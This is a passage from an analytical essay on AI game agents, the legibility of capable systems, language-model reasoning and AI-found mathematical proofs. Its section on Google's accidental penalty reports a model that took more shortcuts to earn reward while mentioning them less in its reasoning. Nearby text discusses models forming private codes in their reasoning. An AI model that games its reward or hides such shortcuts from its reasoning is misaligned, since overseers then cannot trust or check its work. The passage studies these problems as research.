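The agent usually bids a suit it holds, as people do. Its bids are less arbitrary than the Hanabi codes, probably because any bid may become the final one, so bidding a suit it lacks is risky. But a partner who knew only Standard American would misread its two-club opening as a very strong hand. People also use several incompatible systems, and the meaning of a two-heart opening has changed from strong to weak, so comparing the agent with only one system may make it look stranger than it is.

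This agent never played with human partners, so the prediction that its bids would hurt its results with them is untested. Its unfamiliar bids may even have raised its score against WBridge5, which received no explanation of them. In real bridge, players must explain their conventions to their opponents.

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of the training partner more directly. Two agents started as imitations of WBridge5, then one trained with that imitation as a fixed partner and the other with a copy of itself. The table gives each agent's gain in IMPs per deal when it replaced one member of a WBridge5 pair and when two copies of it played against WBridge5.

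| Training partner | Gain as WBridge5's partner | Gain as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Copy of itself | 0.12 | 0.85 |

As the prediction implies, training with a copy produced the better pair, while training with the imitation produced the better partner for WBridge5. The training partner was not the only difference, because the agent trained with a copy also had 16 rounds of training instead of 6. That agent still cooperated with WBridge5 about as well as another WBridge5 did, or better. Self-play from a humanlike start did less damage here than in Diplomacy, perhaps because each round changed the policy only gradually.

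There is little evidence from play with people. One expert, who was also an author of the paper, played 32 deals with the agent trained on the fixed partner and with WBridge5. The agent did better by 0.97 IMPs per deal, but the standard error was 0.76.

### Capture the flag, where the prediction fails

In *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter, capture-the-flag teams try to take the other side's flag while guarding their own. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that learned from the screen image and game points. In a large tournament, they won more often than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates.

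These agents were not poor teammates for people, although that would have been the prediction from how they were trained. One possible reason is that teammates in this game do not have to match each other exactly. A player who follows a teammate or guards the flag is useful under many different plans, while a support order in Diplomacy fails unless it names the right attack. The agents also trained in a population in which each learned its own internal rewards, so they may have met more varied partners than an agent playing with copies of itself.

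Jaderberg calls the agents' navigating, following and defending humanlike, but these are broad categories, and almost any competent team would do all three. People and agents could share these behaviours, as with bluffing in poker, and still differ in when and how often they use them.

The need to cooperate is too broad a predictor. Unfamiliar play seems to hurt results most when partners must match each other's choices exactly, have several equally good ways to do so, and cannot tell each other which one they mean. Hanabi, Diplomacy without messages, and much of bridge bidding meet these conditions. Researchers could test this by varying how closely partners' choices must match within a single game.

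## Whether greater capability makes a system harder to understand

An agent can beat people, or cooperate well with them, without anyone knowing why it makes its choices. Legibility is how well people can, with reasonable effort, follow what a system is doing and why. Researchers disagree about whether legibility falls as systems become more capable. Games are a useful test because programs surpassed the best human players in some games years ago.

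People disagree partly because they conflate three claims: that a system uses concepts people already have, that it uses concepts they could learn, and that someone could explain its decisions briefly. Most Nim players don't know the binary rule, but they can learn it in minutes and then justify every winning move. Poker professionals already understand bluffing, but nobody has a short explanation for exactly how often Pluribus bluffs with each hand. Experts have neither a concept nor a short explanation for the 262-move checkmate in the chess tablebases.

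### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, thinks that as models improve, they become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah called the description "pretty accurate".

The simplest models are easy to understand because they only give each input a weight. Somewhat larger ones lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. Stronger models have room for clean concepts. Olah's example is the image classifier InceptionV1, which he finds easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reach about human-level performance. Beyond that, he thinks their concepts will stay clean but become increasingly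 alien.

In games, human concepts should be clearest in programs about as strong as the best people. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation", but thought the program must have abstractions that Go players lack. He hoped people could learn them, with more effort as systems improve. Hubinger suspects that legibility would fall past that level only for people working without help, and that it might level off or keep rising if other AI systems assisted them.

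AlphaZero's training fits the rising part of the curve, since many human chess concepts became readable from its network as it improved. Probe results are weaker evidence about the final fall, because when a probe fails to find a human concept, it could mean either that the network uses a clear concept that humans don't have or that its representations are muddled.

Even clean concepts may be hard to find. In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan pointed out that people understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside a program rather than studying its moves. Researchers have since used AlphaZero's network to find ideas they could teach chess grandmasters.

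### Tests with image models

Researchers have tested the curve more directly in image models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more strongly. Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, although the models' image classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the network that Olah had used as an example of progress.

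*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) found that this test was flawed because people could sometimes guess correctly by elimination. When uninformative examples replaced the strongly activating ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, rather than the 50% expected by chance.

In their own study, they asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new image or to describe the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a classifier trained with labels scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of the same size classified images better but scored between 71 and 80.

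Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and legibility are unrelated, but they compared only six models, too few to detect a moderate relationship. Models with higher classification accuracy tended to score lower on all three legibility measures, though not significantly. Legibility may therefore still fall as capability rises.

People can also be wrong about how well they understand a model. In the same study, participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. Experts explaining a Go program's moves could likewise be confident but wrong.

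Features were easier to understand when they responded to a small part of the image, and when the model grouped objects into broad categories much as people do. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored 79.6 on the clicking task, compared with 71 for DINOv2. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that measures of interpretability in language models improved with computing power when the developers built in human-readable concepts. AlphaZero's training did not aim for human-readable concepts, so its unfamiliar concepts may partly reflect how it learned and not just its strength.

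### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect different learners to form similar concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that for most physical systems, only a small summary of the details is relevant to things far away. A gas contains a vast number of molecules, for example, but an engineer usually needs to know only its temperature, pressure and volume. He thinks everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

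In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the prediction that learners converge on the same concepts from Wentworth's mathematical description of the summaries. The prediction could still hold even if his mathematics turned out to be wrong. They also criticise the progress of his research so far.

In a board game, the rules take the place of the physical world. AlphaZero's piece values support the hypothesis, because they were close to those in chess textbooks and changed when researchers changed the rules. Both people and the program seem to have found a summary that suits the rules. But small details often matter more in chess than in a gas. Moving one pawn one square can turn a win into a loss, so there is less reason to expect a small summary to be enough.

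A game can have a small, exact summary that a learning program fails to find. In Nim, any set of heaps is equivalent to a single heap. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, are equivalent to one heap of nine, even when more heaps are added to the game. Yet the AlphaZero-style program trained on seven heaps did not find this summary.

The incompatible Hanabi conventions are not evidence against Wentworth, because his hypothesis does not predict agreement where the rules favour no option.

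### Measuring similarity between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument based on measurements. It proposes that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we sense is only a shadow of a more fundamental reality.

To compare two networks, they give both the same n items. Each network turns an item into a list of numbers, and items with similar lists count as neighbours. Write N_A(i) and N_B(i) for the k nearest neighbours of item i in networks A and B. The similarity score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

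$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If one network places a picture of a dog nearest to a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the other places it nearest to a wolf, a fox and a sheep, the score for that picture is 2/3. When an image model is compared with a language model, the image model gets a set of pictures and the language model gets their captions.

Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to image models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

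Three replies in 2026 narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures rise just because networks are wider or have more layers to compare. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions to find the scores expected by chance. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure.

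Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours was mostly coarse. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, but 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. Given a picture of a car, the image model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two image models, or two language models, agreed much more consistently as the collection grew.

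Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models as they worked through 800 reasoning problems. The models' similarity to one another averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers but 0.274 in the later ones, after the point where a probe could begin to predict whether the answer would be correct. The similarity measure was of a kind that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, and untrained models scored higher on it than trained ones. But both averages came from the same networks, so the networks' width alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

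The Platonic representation hypothesis may not apply to game programs. Huh and colleagues apply it to systems that do many tasks, and say that a specialised system might use shortcuts or representations "detached from reality". A program that only plays chess is specialised. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the idea on systems that predict the effects of actions, which would be closer to game programs.

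Similarity between programs would also not make them understandable to people. KataGo and a Go program with a different type of network both failed to defend large rings of stones, so programs can share a blind spot that people do not have. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that similarity scores cannot establish what a representation is about. Two chess networks could respond alike to positions with an exposed king, but this would not show whether either represents king safety or something that usually accompanies it.

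### Yudkowsky on AlphaGo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, saw AlphaGo as a sign that people would struggle to understand more capable systems. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), written during the match with Lee Sedol, he argued that highly optimised strategies often look strange because they lack features that people associate with success. Human players usually try to build a visible lead. AlphaGo selected moves only to maximise its chance of winning, even if by half a point, so the board could look balanced when AlphaGo was nearly certain to win.

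He also argued that explanations based on a program's style stop working as the program gets stronger. People could once say that a chess program moved its queen too much or misunderstood the centre. With modern programs, he thought, the only useful explanation was that the move leads to a win. An expert trying to predict the program's next move could then do no better than guess which move is best.

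People might not recognise a good strategy even after seeing it. Yudkowsky compares them to someone in the 11th century looking at a diagram of an air conditioner, who would not know how pressure affects heat and so could not tell that the machine would cool a house. People did eventually learn this, so the comparison supports the claim that a capable system may use concepts we lack, but not the claim that we could never learn them.

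People can understand AlphaGo's narrow leads once they know that the program ignores the size of its win and so gives up points to make a win safer. This explains a general pattern in its play, but not why it chose one safe move over another.

Before AlphaGo lost its fourth game, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that human professionals could spot its mistakes. After the loss, he said that it partly invalidated his argument and that the program might be "superhuman with bugs". He still thought his argument held for chess programs, which he considered free of such flaws. The later attacks on KataGo support the description "superhuman with bugs". In those attacks, an amateur can see that KataGo is about to lose a large ring of stones.

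Strong chess programs still have styles too. Vladimir Kramnik could describe how successive versions of AlphaZero differed, but only for the earlier part of its training. Separate training runs also led to different preferred replies in the Ruy Lopez. When two moves are about equally good, knowing a program's habits helps predict which it will choose, while knowing that it aims to win does not. Researchers could test Yudkowsky's prediction by asking experts to forecast a program's moves before and after studying its games.

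### Strategies too large for working memory

Strong strategies may also be hard to explain because they do not break into parts small enough for a person to keep in mind. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) links this to people's limited computation, which leads them to use subgoals.

Suppose a win takes 30 moves and the opponent has two sensible replies to each. A player who considers the whole plan at once faces 2³⁰, or about a billion, lines. If the plan has three stages of ten moves, each ending in a position the player knows how to continue from, the player has only 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, lines to check. A program with enough computing power does not need the stages, and its best way to win may not include them.

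Griffiths gives a second reason that people's strategies tend to be easier to explain. People cannot copy knowledge from one brain to another, so they have to teach it. A program can pass on everything it has learned by copying its settings, so its training does not require a strategy that can be taught. For example, human methods for solving a Rubik's cube fit in a short booklet, while a lookup table of the shortest solutions is enormous.

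This is mainly an argument against short explanations. A strategy could combine many familiar concepts in ways too complicated for anyone to follow. If the argument holds for games, experts should often understand parts of a program's plan but not why the whole plan works, as was the case for Michael Redmond with AlphaGo's battles.

The clearest examples, the Rubik's cube table and the 262-move checkmate, come from exhaustive calculation, not learning. AlphaZero cannot store an answer for every chess position, so its network has to find patterns that apply to many of them. Some of those patterns match human concepts, but nothing in training requires the patterns to be few enough or simple enough for a person to use.

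People can also learn to use a strategy without a short explanation, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's ideas. A stronger strategy is not always more complicated. TD-Gammon's preferred opening in backgammon was as easy to play as the one it replaced.

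## Legibility of language models and AI-written mathematics

People can ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, why it gave an answer, whereas Michael Redmond could not ask AlphaGo what a move was for. Many language models also write out long reasoning before they answer. How much that reasoning reveals depends on how the model was trained, and parts of that training resemble features of the games.

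### How the training resembles the games

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human text. Pretraining resembles a human anchor in that it gives them human language and habits. But an anchor penalises an agent for departing from human play throughout its later training. Developers may or may not add such a penalty after pretraining. In Diplomacy, an agent that started from human games but had no anchor got worse at predicting people as self-play went on. Published text also leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A mathematics paper rarely includes the failed attempts, whereas AlphaStar's imitator learned from everything a player did in a game.

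Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as a calculation or a program that must pass tests. As in a game with a clear winner, the reward depends only on the result, however strange the method. But there is no opponent, so the minimax theorem does not apply. Tests also only approximate what a programmer wants, whereas the rules of chess define winning. Dharna and colleagues argue that learning from internet text has not stopped models from exploiting flawed objectives, and can make the problem worse.

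When developers train several agents together and reward the team's result, the agents face the same problem of conventions as Hanabi players. Language models have the advantage that they already share human languages and can explain to each other what they mean. But a team of them can still drift into shorthand if it saves effort and only the team has to read it.

A single model could also develop a private code. It rereads its own reasoning as it writes, so the reasoning works like a message to a copy of itself. If the reward depends only on the answer, training puts no direct pressure on the model to keep its reasoning readable to others.

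### Reasoning in mixed languages

The name of DeepSeek-R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had learned from human writing, because its pretraining text included a great deal of English and Chinese. The Chinese company DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of good reasoning. The model reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational, humanlike reasoning and also trained the model to keep to one language.

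*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers an explanation for the mixing. In a common training method, the model answers the same problem several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose four answers mix languages and three of them are right, while four use one language and two are right. The mixed answers average 3/4, which is above the group's average of 5/8, and the others average 1/2, which is below it, so training favours mixing. In the study's training run, mixed answers consistently did better than the others in their group, and mixing increased as training continued.

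The study also found fewer language switches in R1-Zero than in R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Language mixing is an imperfect measure of readability, because someone who knows both languages can follow a mixed passage, and reasoning in one language can still be confusing.

Other results suggest that training does not always increase language mixing. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) analysed over 80,000 samples of reasoning and found that answers were more likely to be correct when the switching was accurate and less likely when it was dense. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), reinforcement learning shifted the reasoning back towards the language that dominated pretraining. People who ask questions in a less common language may then get reasoning they cannot read, even if it is in ordinary English. In all these cases the models moved between human languages, a much smaller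 change than inventing a code like those in Hanabi.

Readable reasoning can also be uninformative. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that its written steps affect its answer or that they are enough to check it. A model might settle on an answer early and then write plausible steps that had little effect on it.

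### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

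During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

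In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the drop in mentions. If a model can take a shortcut without writing about it, it can easily avoid a penalty on words by leaving a few out, and it loses nothing by doing so. The reasoning may have stayed perfectly readable, but people could learn less from it about what the model was doing. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had not become useless.

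### Models that set their own tasks

Some researchers now train language models by a form of self-play in which one model both sets tasks and solves them. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a model insert bugs into real software and then repair them. Write s for the share of repair attempts that succeed. For a valid bug, the setter's reward is

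$$r = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \end{cases}$$

The setter therefore does best with bugs that are hard but not impossible to fix. For comparison, suppose the solver scores 1 for each successful repair and 0 for each failure.

| Repairs that succeed | Setter's reward | Solver's average score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
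| 10% | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% | −0.62 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 100% | −0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In a zero-sum game, the two roles' payoffs would add up to the same total in every row. Here, both roles gain when the success rate rises from 0% to 10%, so the minimax guarantee does not hold. Making the game zero-sum would restore the guarantee, but it would be useless. A setter that gained exactly what the solver lost would set impossible tasks, so the solver could guarantee itself only a 0% success rate.

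The setter can also earn rewards without teaching the solver much. If a task asked for a number from 1 to 10 and gave no clue to the right one, the solver would succeed 10% of the time and the setter would score 0.82, but the solver would learn nothing. Wei and colleagues rule out tasks this crude by showing the solver the tests it has to pass. With simple instructions, though, their setter drifted towards superficial one-line bugs. They got better results by telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes to the software.

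Self-play can work well without the guarantee. The trained model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two standard sets of software problems, and it stayed ahead of a model trained on bug descriptions and tests supplied by people. It did so even though the test problems were described in ordinary language, which it had never practised on. Training on real software probably helped by keeping the tasks close to ones people care about. But the method rewards repairs that pass the tests, so it doesn't particularly encourage code that a colleague could easily follow.

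### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics has fixed rules, as chess does, and AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a suitably written proof. Proofs should also be easier to understand than moves in Go, because a proof includes the reasons its conclusion is true. But these AI systems learned from human mathematics, so familiar ideas in their proofs are not evidence that a system learning from scratch would find the same ideas.

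The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, points that are close together land in different places. The conjecture stated that points far apart must then land in different places too, and that another map of the same kind could reverse the original.

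On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with a proof assistant. They report that, according to Alpöge, Akhil Mathew prompted the question and the AI system Claude Fable did work that led to the map. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three points to the same place:

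$$F\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right)=F\left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=F\left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=\left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right)$$

Anyone who has the formula for F can check this with school algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick but says that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

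Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote using more elementary methods. It starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different inputs give the product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because any of the three factors can be the linear one, with the other two forming the quadratic. But if the inputs change only slightly, so do the roots, and we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. The map is therefore reversible for small changes but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

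The inputs to this map have too many dimensions, so two conditions reduce them to three. The first fixes how the scale of the product is split between its linear and quadratic factors, and the second keeps only some of the products. With the right choice of products, a polynomial change of coordinates turns the remaining inputs into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirms this by calculation but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

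Most of the counterexample can now be explained with ideas that mathematicians already had. This explanation came afterwards and doesn't show how Fable arrived at the map. People can also disagree about when an explanation is complete. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but leaves their coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces those coefficients, apart from simple changes of variable, but it relies on the step he cannot fully explain.

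### Proofs that people have and have not understood

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are yes-or-no variables and whose output lies between 0 and 1. It states that if such a polynomial has low degree and its output varies noticeably, at least one variable must noticeably influence it. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that its research system had found with an unreleased Anthropic model.

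The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because a proof checker had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. The certificate alone would have been good evidence that the theorem was true but would not have explained why.

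Four of those experts wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which divides the proof into four main steps and connects each to earlier research. It proves a weaker bound than the original to make the main ideas clearer, much as a chess player might choose a slower win because the plan is easier to follow. The four also used Anthropic's public models while working out the proof. This fits Evan Hubinger's suggestion that legibility need not fall as systems improve if other AI systems help people understand them.

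Another AI proof looked much stranger to the expert who described it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to compute even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years.

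Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and to state one key property she had to ask a model to combine claims from all over the text. She also said that the proof invented a "completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information) and called it "alien craziness". Better writing could make the paper easier to read, but would not necessarily make the proof less strange. She suspected that there might also be a proof using a more natural code, in which case the strangeness would come from this particular proof rather than the theorem. She texted these first impressions on the evening of the release, and they may have changed with study.

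A proof's length is weaker evidence of alien ideas. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalisation of this hypothesis about prime numbers in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Reading them at one line per second would take about 200 days without a break. But a proof checker needs details that a mathematician would skip, so a very long file may contain a short human argument.

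A surprising theorem can have an unsurprising proof. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and many experts were confident that ω was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes his shock when OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. The experts had misjudged the problem, but we can't infer from this whether they will find the proof hard to follow. Aaronson does say that the fast method released in October, which gave one half of the result, used a completely different approach from earlier methods.

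These few cases cannot show how often AI proofs use familiar ideas. Mathematicians are more likely to write a clear account of a proof they understand, so published explanations probably make AI proofs look more familiar than they are. First reactions may make them look less familiar than they are, because few new proofs are easy to follow on first reading.

### Solving problems without understanding them

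*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, because people needed the insight to find it. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists object that companies often rush to announce AI solutions without identifying the new ideas or writing them up properly.

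Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, covers thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks a community of mathematicians can interpret AI proofs in the same way.

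The Aaronson–Ambainis proof supports Nguyen, since a small group of experts in the field turned it into something others could study. But that took effort, and few such experts are available to do the same for each of 372 results. The medallists' complaint does not depend on AI ideas being alien, because even a familiar argument stays illegible in practice if nobody has time to work through it. AI systems can produce proofs faster than mathematicians can digest them.

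### Conditional forecasts

If developers reward only correct answers, models' written reasoning will probably stay in human languages but become harder to follow as training gets longer. Pretraining makes human language the easiest starting point, but the reward does little to keep the reasoning clear. Researchers could test this by planting errors in reasoning from different stages of training and asking people to find them. If people do equally well at every stage, the prediction is wrong.

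If models lose reward for mentioning shortcuts in their reasoning, they should mention them less often but may not take fewer. Google's run is direct evidence for this, though only from one small model. The cause is simple enough that it should apply to other models.

Penalising departures from human reasoning throughout training should keep a model's methods familiar where familiar methods work nearly as well as the alternatives. The penalty will help least on problems where an unfamiliar method does much better, because a large enough advantage outweighs it, as happens in piKL, the Diplomacy method. Models trained this way may therefore be least legible on the hardest problems, where people most need an explanation.

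Agents that practise only with copies of themselves are likely to develop shorthand that outsiders misread, especially if sending messages takes time or costs money. Training with people and with other developers' models should reduce this. The evidence comes mainly from Hanabi and Diplomacy, so the forecast is less certain for agents that can ask one another what they mean. Replacing one member of a trained team with an outsider would show how much the team depends on private conventions.

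A model that sets its own tasks should improve fastest on the kinds of task it sets most often, and may keep blind spots elsewhere, as KataGo did. Tasks based on real software or real scientific data should leave fewer blind spots than tasks the model invents freely.

If models are rewarded only for proofs that pass a checker, the number of correct proofs that nobody understands will probably keep growing. Developers could give extra reward when a weaker model gets better at solving related problems after studying the proof. A similar test helped researchers choose which of AlphaZero's concepts to teach to grandmasters. The extra reward would favour proofs with reusable ideas, although an idea that one model can learn from another may still be hard for people.
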